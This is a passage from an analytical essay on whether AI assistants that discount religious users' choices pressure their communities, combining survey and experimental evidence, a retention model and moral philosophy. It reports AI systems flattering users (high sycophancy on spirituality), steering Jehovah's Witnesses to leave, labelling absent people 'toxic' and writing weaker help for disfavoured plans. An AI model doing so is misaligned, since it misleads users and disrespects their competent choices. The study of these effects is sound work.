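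If an assistant that respects the choice becomes available in all fifty villages, people in those ten gain an adviser that takes them seriously. If the assistant always discounts the choice, they are hardly worse off than before. In the other forty villages, an assistant that discounts the choice does harm only to the extent that people use it instead of their doctor or trust it over him. The harm a biased assistant does depends on whose advice it replaces. The auditor would lose something if she stopped talking to the former teacher who understands her. But a woman with the same plan and nobody to help her might never write to the prioress without an assistant, and she would be better off sending a flat application than not applying.

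## From discounted choices to pressure on a community

If the auditor ignores the paragraph about burnout and enters the convent anyway, the assistant has discounted her choice without affecting the convent. An assistant changes a community only through what people do after the conversation. Usually, someone asks about a matter that touches the community's way of life, the response leaves them with a doubt or a new belief, and they act on it in a way that affects others, as when a couple leave a church and raise their children outside it. Weaker help, such as the auditor's flat application, can affect a community without changing what anyone believes.

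### How many people ask

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five do (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The age gap matters because people often decide early in adult life whether to keep the religion they grew up in. ABC News, covering the same survey, reported that 49% of adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used one daily.

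Anthropic sampled about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and classified roughly 38,000 of them, or 6%, as requests for personal guidance, such as questions that start with "Should I…?". The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that 27% of these were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. That leaves at most a quarter for everything else, including faith. But the man who won't pay interest would probably be counted under finance and the Jehovah's Witness under health. The auditor might not be counted at all, because she asks for a letter and a plan, not what she should do.

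### What people come to believe

AI writing tools can shift people's opinions, at least briefly. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good for society. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said that it is, compared with 35% of a control group, a small shift of about 0.2 standard deviations.

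Few people noticed the slant, and only 30% of those whose own view the assistant contradicted thought its suggestions were unbalanced. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that attitudes still shifted when his team alerted people to the bias before or after the task.

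*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a mechanism: people who write with an AI evaluate the ideas on the screen instead of drawing ideas from memory. If the auditor asks for a letter to her friends and the draft apologises for her decision, she may spend an hour improving the apology, though she would never have written one herself.

Religious commitment is harder to change than an opinion about social media. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in writing with AI, cites earlier work in which implicit biases shifted briefly but, unlike weaker attitudes, were hard to change meaningfully. A faith practised since childhood probably resembles those biases more than the weaker attitudes. People defer most readily when they have little to go on. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked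 mostly happy or mostly sad, and when an AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. A teenager who is already wavering may have similarly little to go on, unlike a woman who has stayed at a convent four times.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and its collaborators, used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and for signs that they had done so. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The study detected no case in which a user had made a value judgment at odds with their own values. This is some evidence against a large effect, but a user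 whose values had drifted might not know it, and would have little reason to come back and report it.

### What people do

The best evidence on whether people act on AI advice comes from a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. In the control group, whose conversations had also produced some advice, 59.5% said they had followed it.

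The figure of 75.6% can easily mislead because participants reported on their own behaviour. A man who was going to update his CV anyway could truthfully say that he had followed the advice to update it. Still, people were not much more careful when more was at stake, and they followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Religious believers were more likely than others to say they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues don't know why, and the trial doesn't show that believers would follow advice to give up their religion. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when the reasons given for it were poor.

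Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with an AI model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants grew slightly more willing to take its advice each day. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The third group, whose assistant drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand, showed no such drop. Every group used an AI, so part of the change may come from answering the same questions twice. If people also become less comfortable asking others outside the experiment, that weakens the protection other advisers give, because an auditor who no longer feels like calling her old teacher won't hear that the convent sounds right for her.

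Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in about 270 of 1.5 million real conversations (0.018%). They treat this as a lower bound, since people who regret an action seldom return to say so.

None of these studies followed people for longer than about three weeks, and none measured whether anyone left a religion, joined one or abandoned a practice. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting effect on well-being, but the effects of a decision about religion could take years to appear. The evidence supports short-term shifts in opinion and a general willingness to act on advice, but not lasting changes in how people live.

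### Staying, joining and answering relatives

A 19-year-old who grew up as a Jehovah's Witness might ask an assistant, after a bad week, whether it is normal to feel trapped. Nearly all the models that Israelsen and colleagues tested encouraged Witnesses to leave, so the assistant may encourage him to leave too. It may also echo his mood, and a sycophantic assistant would praise his faith if he asked after a good week. Anthropic's study of personal guidance, as quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 38% of those about spirituality.

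But leaving is harder to reverse than staying. He can stay and ask again next week, but if he leaves a community that shuns former members, he may lose his family and find it very hard to return. An assistant that echoed each mood equally could therefore still increase departures, because one bad week can be enough for someone to leave.

Outsiders who think of joining a community have fewer ties to it than members do. The young Witness has friends at the Kingdom Hall, but the auditor knows few nuns, and no one at the convent will miss her if she never applies. If the advice delays her by a year, a promotion or a new relationship may be enough to keep her from joining, even if her beliefs haven't changed. She may well be happy with either, but the convent raises no children of its own and depends on recruits from outside.

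When the auditor tells her mother about the convent, the mother may ask an assistant how to respond. Chatbots tend to side with the person asking, and their advice does not by default tell people they are wrong, according to research reported in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called people who weren't present "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. It also wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some users later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". A polished message about cults from her mother may do more to keep the auditor out of the convent than any advice an assistant could give the auditor herself.

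If the auditor's mother, brother and best friend each consult the same assistant before they talk to her, she may hear one worry about burnout three times over dinner and, as with the three services that run on one model, mistake it for three opinions. (An assistant that told all three to ask her what draws her to the convent would spread its influence in the same way, to her advantage.)

### Hiding a commitment or changing a practice

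A community can keep all its members and still feel pressure. Suppose the man who won't pay interest notices that the assistant argues with him whenever he mentions Islam, so he starts telling it that he dislikes debt. This may work well, since the assistant can follow his rule without knowing the reason for it. But if it treats the rule as a preference, it may drop the rule when following it looks expensive, and fail to suggest contracts designed for Muslim buyers. Leaving out his religion also makes the problem harder to detect. If most Muslims who had this trouble did the same, a company that searched its records for unfair treatment of Muslims would find fewer cases as the problem got worse.

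No study cited here measures how often people hide a religious commitment from an assistant. The closest evidence is about speech. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research on voice assistants and reports that some users soften their accents when speaking to them. Akbulut and colleagues' participants, by contrast, revealed more about themselves each day, but they were talking to a friendly model about relationships and had no particular reason to hide anything.

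Practices can also change without anyone hiding them. The closest test is an earlier study, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). *When Stereotypes GTG* summarises its findings, saying that Indian participants who wrote with an AI gave more generic or exoticised descriptions of Indian festivals and foods. Only their descriptions changed, not how they celebrated, but descriptions can matter to a community that teaches through them. Suppose a volunteer at a conservative church uses an assistant each year to revise the course for engaged couples. If the section on the husband's authority gets a little shorter and vaguer every time, after ten years the course teaches something the church never decided to teach.

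Sourati and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people absorb the style and ideas of a model's output and reproduce them in their own writing. They cite falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing as signs that this has begun. That evidence concerns style, so it is only weak evidence about doctrine. Religions also revise their teaching for good reasons. The church in the example would have no complaint if its members had debated the husband's authority and dropped it. To tell pressure from ordinary change, an observer would have to know whether the members would have chosen the new wording if they had seen the old wording beside it.

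### A community of 10,000

A simple model shows how large these individual effects could be in total. Consider a hypothetical religious community of 10,000 adults that gains almost all its members by birth. Each adult has on average 1.25 children who survive to adulthood (2.5 per couple). Retention, the share of people raised in the community who stay as adults, is 82%. Each generation is then $1.25 \times 0.82 = 1.025$ times as large as the one before.

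Now suppose that 40% of the young adults who would otherwise stay ask an assistant about it, and that the assistant turns 10% of those away. If $b$ is the number of surviving children per adult, $r$ the retention without the assistant, $s$ the share of would-be stayers who consult it and $q$ the share of those it turns away, then

$$\text{growth factor} = b\,r\,(1 - sq)$$

Here $sq$ is 4%. Retention falls to 78.7% and the growth factor to 0.984, so a community that had been growing slowly starts to shrink. The table shows results under different assumptions, all with 1.25 children per adult.

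| Scenario | Retention | Growth factor | Adults after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 82.0% | 1.025 | 11,300 |
| 40% consult it, 10% of those leave | 78.7% | 0.984 | 9,200 |
| 40% consult it, 1% of those leave | 81.7% | 1.021 | 11,100 |
| 80% consult it, 10% of those leave | 75.4% | 0.943 | 7,500 |
| 40% consult it, 10% of those leave, in the first generation only | 78.7%, then 82.0% | 0.984, then 1.025 | 10,900 |

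The community switches from growth to decline only because it was barely growing to begin with. With 1.25 children per adult, it shrinks if retention is below 80%. If adults had 1.5 children each, the community would grow either way, to about 28,200 without the assistant and 23,000 with it. Whatever the birth rate and initial retention, after five generations the community is $0.96^5 = 0.815$ times the size it would otherwise have been, or about 18% smaller.

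The weakest assumption is that the assistant leads 10% of the people who consult it to leave the community. No study has measured this figure, and it's high for a single conversation. If the assistant discounted 30% of these young adults' choices, a third of the people affected would have to leave to reach 10%. The figure is more plausible over years of use. Someone who asks 20 questions that touch on the community's way of life, each with an independent 0.5% chance of leading them to leave, has a 9.5% chance of leaving overall. But the chances may not be independent, because a person who has dismissed ten sceptical replies will probably dismiss the eleventh.

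The model must also count only people who would have stayed without the assistant and who never come back. Many who leave after talking to one would have left anyway. Others will leave because they learned something true that their elders had kept from them. The model counts these departures too, even though they don't result from discounting.

Five generations is well over a century, and companies replace their AI models within months, so a constant effect is hard to defend. The last row of the table may be closer to what would happen if a developer found and corrected the error. Even then, the community would remain about 4% smaller than it would have been. The calculation also keeps retention the same in later generations. Retention might rise if the least committed families leave first, or fall if young people can no longer find anyone to marry.

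Communities that grow by recruitment behave differently. Suppose a convent gains one nun every two years and each stays for 40 years, so that it settles at 20 nuns. If an assistant dissuades 4% of would-be entrants, the convent will settle at about 19 instead. The loss doesn't compound, because nuns have no children to raise in the faith.

### Advisers that push in opposite directions

Of every 1,000 young adults raised in the community of 10,000 people, 820 would stay and 180 would leave if nobody influenced them. If 40% of each group ask for advice, that makes 328 would-be stayers and 72 would-be leavers. The single assistant turns 33 of the 328 away from staying.

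Suppose instead that they consult a mixed pool of advisers, half favouring leaving and half favouring staying. The advisers who favour leaving see 164 would-be stayers and persuade 16 of them to leave. For the community to grow as before, the advisers who favour staying would have to persuade 16 of the 36 would-be leavers they see, almost half, to remain. If they persuaded only 10%, they would keep about 4, and retention would be 80.7%, which is still enough for slow growth. Thirteen converts from outside would make up the remaining difference, and advisers who favour the community may well bring some in.

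The effects of an assistant's advice can also nearly cancel over time. If one generation's assistant makes the community 4% smaller than it would have been and the next generation's makes it 4% larger, the combined factor is $0.96 \times 1.04 \approx 0.998$. The losses build up only if the advice keeps making the community smaller.

An adviser with no preference can still shrink a community. Suppose a single assistant reverses the plans of 10% of the people who consult it, whether they meant to stay or leave. It turns away 33 would-be stayers and keeps 7 would-be leavers, so retention falls to 79.4% and the community shrinks slightly. This happens because most of the people whose plans it reverses had meant to stay. So when a community loses members after its young people start using an assistant, the loss doesn't prove that the assistant's value standard disfavours the community.

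### Models of religious decline

The retention model treats each person's decision as separate, but people also look at what others around them do. Abrams, Yaple and Wiener (2010), in *A mathematical model of social group competition*, which appeared in a journal in 2011, model religious decline with this in mind. They divide a society into people with a religion and people without one, and assume that each group attracts converts according to its size and its perceived utility. Perceived utility covers social, economic and political benefits as well as moral and spiritual fit. If $x$ is the unaffiliated share of the population and $u$ is the perceived utility of having no religion, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

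$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\left[(1-x)\,x^a\,u - x\,(1-x)^a\,(1-u)\right]$$

The constant $c$ sets the speed of change and $a$ sets how much a group's size matters. The term with $u$ counts people who give up religion, and the term with $1-u$ counts people who take it up. Abrams and colleagues compared the equation with census data from 85 places and found that $a = 1$ was a reasonable choice. The equation then simplifies to

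$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,x(1-x)(2u-1)$$

This is logistic growth, the S-shaped curve that also describes many epidemics. The estimate of $u$ was 0.56 for the Netherlands and 0.70 for the Swiss canton of Schwyz. If the model is right, nearly 70% of the Dutch will have no religion by mid-century.

In this model, an assistant could lower the perceived utility of belonging. It could do so by applying a value standard that disfavours a religion, or simply by competing with a congregation, which offers its members company, comfort and someone to ask about a difficult marriage. An assistant that provides some of this lowers the congregation's relative value, even if the assistant speaks warmly of the faith.

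With $a = 1$, a tiny change in religion's perceived utility, $u$, can reverse the long-run outcome. Everybody ends up religious if $u$ is 0.51, and religion disappears if it is 0.49. A very slight nudge from an assistant could therefore be enough, but its effect would be slow, because change at $u = 0.51$ is about 15 times slower than at $u = 0.65$. The result also depends on $a$ being at least 1. With $a = 0.5$, the same drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would only reduce the religious share from 52% to 48%, and both groups would survive indefinitely.

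Abrams and colleagues also tested whether a close-knit community could protect itself by limiting contact with outsiders. In their simulations, even a few outside contacts were enough for the whole society to reach the same final state, only later. The delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the strength of outside ties and that of inside ties. Raising this ratio from 1% to 10% halves the delay. An assistant on every teenager's phone might count as an outside tie for a closed community, if teenagers respond to it as they would to an acquaintance.

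The model has serious limits. It assumes that perceived utility stays constant, although Abrams and colleagues accept that it can change abruptly. They infer utility from the census figures rather than measuring it, so a good fit can't show why people left. They also concede that a logistic curve would be a natural first guess for such data without any theory. Their data predate today's assistants and so contain no evidence about AI. The equation also includes conversion but not births, which keep the community of 10,000 growing while it loses 18% of its young people in every generation.

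Other models have less drastic results. In *An improved mathematical model of social group competition*, Breslavsky (2011) lets the benefit each member brings to the others vary with the size of the group. A group with a lower maximum benefit can then keep a significant share of the population. *Nonequilibrium phase transitions and absorbing states in a model* (2024) separates committed believers from uncommitted ones and adds people who never change their minds, who can alter the course of the whole system. In the community of 10,000, a few hundred families who will stay whatever an assistant tells them would keep membership from falling below a certain size, provided enough of their children feel the same way.

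## Whether the pressure is wrong

A religious community can shrink without anyone having wronged it. Its young people may see more of the world and prefer other parts of it. Even if an assistant caused the loss, it takes a further argument to show that somebody acted badly. That argument has four premises:

1. An assistant discounts some choices that people have made competently.
2. These errors share a value standard, so they recur and fall mostly on particular ways of life.
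3. The errors change what some people do.
4. It is objectionable for one party to change many lives through mistaken judgments of this kind, even if the effect on each person is small.

The pressure on those ways of life is therefore objectionable, meaning there is a real reason against it. Something else could still outweigh that reason, such as the good an assistant does for people who have no other adviser.

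### Choices made under constraint

The evidence for the first premise is indirect, because nobody has measured how often an assistant discounts competent choices. The premise also depends on how many choices are competent. The auditor is an easy case, since her parents would rather she kept her job, but a sceptic will think of someone whose community taught her what to want and would punish her for wanting anything else.

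Feminist philosophers disagree about such people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* includes veiling, arranged marriage and extreme deference to a husband among the "hard cases". *Minds of Their Own* (Narayan 2002) discusses the Pirzada, a Sufi community in India whose women live largely in seclusion and wear a burqa in public. The women complain that the burqa makes them faint in the heat and trip into drains, and they call themselves "frogs in a well" because seclusion has kept them ignorant. But many also see the burqa as part of who they are, and some use it to go to the cinema while their husbands think they are at the bazaar. They fit neither of the pictures outsiders tend to have, of a prisoner who veils only because others force her or a dupe who accepts everything about the practice. Narayan concludes that they are choosing a bundle, because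 they want some parts of the practice and lack the power to remove the rest.

Narayan therefore proposes a "thin" test. A choice is autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion, even under strong social pressure or with only one morally acceptable option. Most people who ask an assistant for help with a religious commitment would pass. However, Narayan offers this as a test for when the state may use force, and an adviser who asks a question isn't using force. The procedural benchmark used for the discount rate is stricter, since it also requires the choice to be informed and stable.

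In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) criticises theories that treat decent social conditions as part of autonomy itself. These theories imply that oppression by itself makes people less autonomous than those who dominate them. Khader objects that this would justify treating oppressed people's decisions with "greater scrutiny and suspicion". She also thinks outsiders often miss what a practice does for the people who follow it. In an example she takes from Narayan, women veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity. An adviser who doesn't know this will underestimate what the women would lose by giving up the veil.

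Khader is mainly worried about coercion and other paternalism that places heavy burdens on people, and a paragraph on burnout is much milder. But extra scrutiny is a form of discounting, so her objection to discounting still applies, as does her claim that new opportunities can't make up for losing the ability to live by one's own values. An assistant that steers the auditor towards a sabbatical gives her another option when she already had the one she wanted.

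Critics of thin tests have a good case too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Paul Benson, in which an 18-year-old student with good grades and many friends feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body. Nobody forces her, and reflection may not help, because she has absorbed the norm so deeply that she judges herself by it. If some women who ask for help with veiling are like her, then under the first premise, some sound hesitation counts as error.

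The student, though, got her norms from the fashion industry, not from a minority religion. An adviser who worries about ingrained norms should question her beauty treatments as readily as a burqa. The adviser should also ask the colleague whose parents drilled ambition into her the same questions about making partner. An adviser who questions only the burqa is probably reacting to the burqa itself rather than to ingrained norms. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* reports that some Western feminists have attributed the choices of women in poorer countries to "false consciousness" or adapted preferences, and that people often allege that religious women are the most subjugated of all.

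### Fixed places and unlimited approval

A critic could accept that an assistant's errors share a cause but ask why that matters, since independent advisers would make just as many on average. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) develop a careful version of this challenge in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which is mostly about hiring and the fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same candidates out of every firm.

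This fear leaves out the fact that firms can't all hire the same person. If they share a ranking, the first takes the top candidate, the next takes the runner-up, and so on. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work however the firms choose. Hedden and Raghavan also calculate one candidate's risk of going unhired in a market with three candidates and two firms that each hire one. A shared ranking can take six forms, and she comes last in two of them. Two separate rankings can combine in 36 ways, and she misses out in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, her risk is one in three in both cases.

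Whether a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture to shut out a whole group depends on what the available algorithms are like. Ninety algorithms are less likely than one to put the same group at the bottom, but a candidate can lose without being at the bottom of any list. She could be second on all 90 and still get nothing if each firm has a different favourite. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, a shared one is sure to shut out a group, while a mixture may not. If none of them is that biased, a shared algorithm can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture could by bad luck.

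These results depend on the number of jobs being fixed. An adviser's respect is not limited in that way, because an assistant can take the auditor seriously without any other user losing anything. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a candidate would be more likely to find work when the firms used different algorithms. They set this case aside because it assumes that variety creates jobs. The equivalent assumption about advice is natural, since several different advisers can give more people at least one sympathetic hearing. That is why systemic failure was much rarer with three independent services than with three that shared a standard.

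Hedden and Raghavan's example of film awards resembles advice more than hiring does, because every jury can honour the same actor. Juries with a shared ranking would therefore leave more actors without a prize. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit this, since viewers would lose interest in a ceremony that repeated the last one. They expect a similar limit with generative AI, because people who use it to produce content need to stand out from their competitors. But the auditor isn't competing with anyone and gains nothing from an unusual resignation letter. A company might still attract devout customers with an assistant that serves them better, if they can tell that other assistants serve them badly.

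The argument from fixed numbers applies to some of the help people ask for. Suppose a devout woman applies to a business school with 100 places, and the assistant writes her a weak essay because its standard disfavours her plan to run a missionary charity. If the school rejects her because of the essay, someone else gets the place and the school still admits 100 people. But if a convent has room for every suitable applicant and rejects a woman because of a weak application, no one else takes her place.

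This difference also affects two moral arguments that Hedden and Raghavan reject for hiring. One comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argues that people shut out everywhere by a shared system could reasonably reject it if a feasible alternative that imposes little burden would shut out fewer people, not just different ones. Hedden and Raghavan reply that no alternative would leave fewer people jobless. But some alternatives would leave fewer people without any adviser who takes them seriously, so Creel's argument applies to advice if one of them imposes little enough burden.

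The second argument draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that job candidates differ in merit, so their claims are unequal. But two people who have made equally competent choices about their own lives have equal claims to respect for those choices. They don't need a lottery, because both can receive that respect.

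Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that one algorithm would leave the same people jobless every year, because a decent algorithm would respond when people gained new qualifications. But a Jehovah's Witness can't improve his standing with a hostile adviser in this way unless he stops being a Witness.

Some of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments for a shared system apply well to advice. When algorithms differ, candidates gain by sending more applications, which is easier for people with money. Likewise, a rich woman can keep consulting careers counsellors until one takes her seriously, while a poor woman may have only an AI assistant. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that bias may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. The same is true of advice, since a tester can examine one assistant but not every relative and counsellor in the country.

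The bias may be hard to find and even harder to remove. An auditor can inspect a hiring algorithm's ranking, but an assistant's bias may lie in the warmth of a letter, and the tester has to think of trying a case that involves nuns. Removing the bias also requires the company to agree that the result is a fault. Even with the old psychiatric manual, which was a single public text, critics could point to the exact entry on homosexuality for years before the profession removed it.

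### Small effects from one source

The third premise is plausible but unproven, since no study has shown that an assistant's advice has a lasting effect on how people live. If the premise is false, the convent can't complain about pressure, though the auditor still can about her letter.

The fourth premise is about small effects, which come in different kinds. Suppose 1,000 women each spend ten seconds reading an unwanted paragraph about burnout. They lose less than three hours between them, and nobody has a serious complaint. Now suppose the paragraph also has a 1% chance of making each woman give up her plan to enter a convent. On average, ten women will lose the life they had chosen, although no one can tell which ten. The objection in this case doesn't rely on adding up trivial harms, because a few people suffer large ones.

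Other effects build up too gradually for anyone to notice, as when a volunteer uses an assistant each year to revise a church's marriage course. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes the pain of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse. Together they cause agony, and Parfit thought that each of them acts wrongly. Part of the puzzle is how to blame separate people for a total that none of them produced alone. A company that trains an assistant used by millions does not have that excuse, because all of the small effects come from its assistant.

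Even so, the premise is too broad. If a bestselling novelist persuades 10,000 readers that convents waste lives, she may be mistaken, but she hasn't wronged the convents. Her readers know whose opinion they are getting and can put the book down. An assistant is in much the same position if it openly disagrees with the auditor and then writes her an excellent letter.

A more defensible premise would cover only influence that works through discounting, such as weaker help, one-sided facts or an agent that pursues its own goal. This would make the argument harder to use. Among people who leave a community after talking to an assistant, only those moved by steering or poor help would count, not those convinced by a fair argument, and a membership register doesn't show why people left.

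A company may be at fault for putting pressure on people even if it never meant to. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, objects to a similar appeal to intention in the debate about minority rights. As she reads him, the philosopher Will Kymlicka condemns groups that intentionally restrict their members' rights but is much more lenient about side effects, even predictable ones. Halley finds it troubling to give intention so much importance. If predictable side effects count against a church, they should count against a company too, at least once it has seen the pattern in tests.

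### Experiments in living

Uniform pressure can also harm people who don't want to join the communities it affects. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that people are fallible and that most of their truths are half-truths. He infers that society needs different "experiments of living" as well as different opinions, and that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". A convent gives outsiders some evidence of what life is like without money or a career. If an assistant's mistaken advice leads convents to close, outsiders lose that evidence.

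Hedden and Raghavan give a mathematical version of this concern, which they consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, people choose one after another between two options of unknown value. Each person sees how earlier choices turned out and picks whichever option has done better so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck at the start, people stop choosing it and never learn that they were wrong. Separate groups that can't see one another's results are less likely to all make this mistake. In simulations with 1,000 choices, society identified the better option more often when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups do better than one.

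Hedden and Raghavan think this matters less in hiring, where firms can't all take the same candidate and so have to try others. In their simulations of hiring, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate judgments still did better unless the shared system pooled everything the separate firms knew. Ways of life are closer to the first model, because any number of people can choose the same one. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the theorem is a strong reason to prefer variety in such settings.

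The model's main weakness here is that it treats one option as best for everyone. A convent may be the best life for the auditor but make her colleague miserable. An experiment also needs only a few people to keep it going. Hedden and Raghavan note that people learn enough if some of them ignore the recommendations, and committed believers are likely to do so. On the other hand, people in the model find out how earlier choices went, whereas an assistant may never learn whether the auditor was happy after thirty years in the convent.

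Mill's views only partly support traditional communities. He thought people miss an important part of happiness when other people's customs govern how they live, so he might have welcomed an assistant that led a young Jehovah's Witness to ask whether he really believed. But a standard that millions of people take from one assistant can itself become a custom. In the next chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses Mormon polygamy, which he strongly disliked. He didn't object to critics sending missionaries to preach against it, but he opposed using force against adults who had accepted it and were free to leave. An assistant that states its disagreement is like one of those missionaries, except that the community may also use it for everyday work such as writing letters, a situation Mill didn't consider.

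### If the standard is correct

A universalist holds that some judgments about how to live are correct for everyone, so all advisers should apply them. On this view, variety among advisers would only mean that luck decides who gets good advice. Suppose one assistant had advised every American patient in 1965 and had correctly held that homosexuality was not an illness. It would have been far better than a varied profession in which most psychiatrists were wrong. The Hedgehog Review's *Women and Moral Diversity* attributes a related view to the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who thought it intolerable to refuse to judge practices such as child marriage and unequal divorce laws merely because they belong to another culture.

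Some of this is compatible with the argument. Child marriage harms someone who can't consent to it, so resisting it doesn't discount anyone's competent choice about their own life. Even a correct standard doesn't determine who should decide. The assistant might be right that the auditor would be happier as a partner in her firm, but the decision would still be hers. A universalist who accepts Wolf's Reason View may disagree, but would still have to show that the auditor can't see the reasons for staying.

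Universalists also need to know which of their judgments are correct. Suppose a company is 95% sure of each of its standard's judgments about fifty ways of life, and its errors are independent. The chance that all fifty judgments are right is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, and the company should expect to be wrong about two or three. Under a shared standard, people who follow those two or three ways of life will meet the same error everywhere the standard is used. A cautious universalist would therefore want an assistant to discount people's choices rarely, and only where confidence is very high.

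One could also try to build a better single standard by combining many people's judgments, so that it doesn't reflect only one point of view. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this for hiring, with 1,000 candidates of varying quality and firms that estimated it imperfectly. The firms picked the best candidates when they shared a ranking based on the average of all their estimates. They did almost as well with separate rankings, and worst when they shared a ranking based on a single estimate.

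But averaging worked because the simulated firms' errors were independent. Hedden and Raghavan point out that real people share errors, such as overrating attractive applicants and underrating those with foreign accents. If most people think joining a convent wastes a degree, averaging their judgments will preserve that view. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that collecting every hiring manager's opinion might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

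### Decline without injustice

The liberal philosopher John Rawls accepted Isaiah Berlin's view that no social world is without loss. Even a perfectly just society will make some ways of life harder to maintain, and a few will die out. Families may find it difficult to raise children in a strict faith when those children are free to read anything and marry anyone. Rawls thought such losses could be regrettable without being unjust.

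If he is right, the decline of a community doesn't by itself show that anyone has wronged it. A loss as large as the one in the retention model could come entirely from accurate answers to young people's questions. *Cultural Success*, a paper by the political theorist Alan Patten, distinguishes a right to a culture's success from a right to fair conditions in which to pursue it. The four premises require only a right to fair conditions. A community that loses members because an assistant gives them worse help has a complaint about those conditions, even if it is growing overall.

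Rawls's position also limits how a company could defend its assistant's standard. Public Discourse (2021) explains that, as Rawls knew, even a "neutral" society promotes some ways of life, such as tolerant ones. He defended this by arguing that citizens need tolerance to cooperate fairly, without appealing to any theory of the good life. A company could use that defence for an assistant that refuses to help a man harass his neighbours over their religion, but not for one that undervalues enclosed convents, because a nun's withdrawal from the world doesn't stop other citizens from cooperating fairly.

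### Members whom deference would fail

An assistant that tries hard not to pressure a community may end up siding with the people who run it. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk, Okin insists that anyone who claims rights for a group must make sure its women are consulted, not only its elders or men. She describes a 73-year-old Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years and left her with no income. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. After protests that judges had interfered with Muslim law, the government passed an act in 1986 that overturned the ruling. (Indian courts have since read the act more generously to divorced women.) In Israel, Orthodox law governs marriage between Jews, and a woman whose husband refuses her a bill of divorce can't remarry.

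These laws also affect women who never seek a divorce. Okin draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people who can leave easily have more influence while they stay. If a husband can leave easily and his wife can't, he has more power over their joint decisions. So when a woman says she has chosen to give up her job, her choice may reflect her weak bargaining position. One reply is that such women benefit overall from the survival of their way of life. Okin answers that men are rarely asked to give up equal treatment for the sake of their culture.

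Parekh's *Varied Moral World* sets out how much different thinkers ask of minority communities. Chandran Kukathas requires them to let dissenters leave. Kymlicka also wants them to respect basic liberties and treat the sexes equally. Okin thinks even this is not enough, because many practices that keep women subordinate are too subtle to police by law. An assistant can reach some of these women in private, for example by telling a wife what she would be entitled to after a divorce when nobody around her will. If it held back out of respect for her community, it would be abandoning her.

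Discounting concerns an individual's authority over her own life, so the argument doesn't support deferring to elders. An assistant should fully help a wife who wants to know how to leave, as well as one who wants to stay, but it can't always tell whether a woman is speaking for herself.

Suppose 1,000 women ask for help preparing for an arranged marriage, and their families are forcing 150 of them. Among another 1,000 women who found their own husbands, families are forcing 20. A careful adviser has a reason to ask women in the first group whether anyone is pressuring them, even if she asks fewer women in the second. As with the Witness due for surgery, asking doesn't by itself discount a woman's choice. Most of the 850 who chose freely will say no and can then expect proper help. If the assistant keeps asking or slips a warning into the wedding speech, it is discounting their choices.

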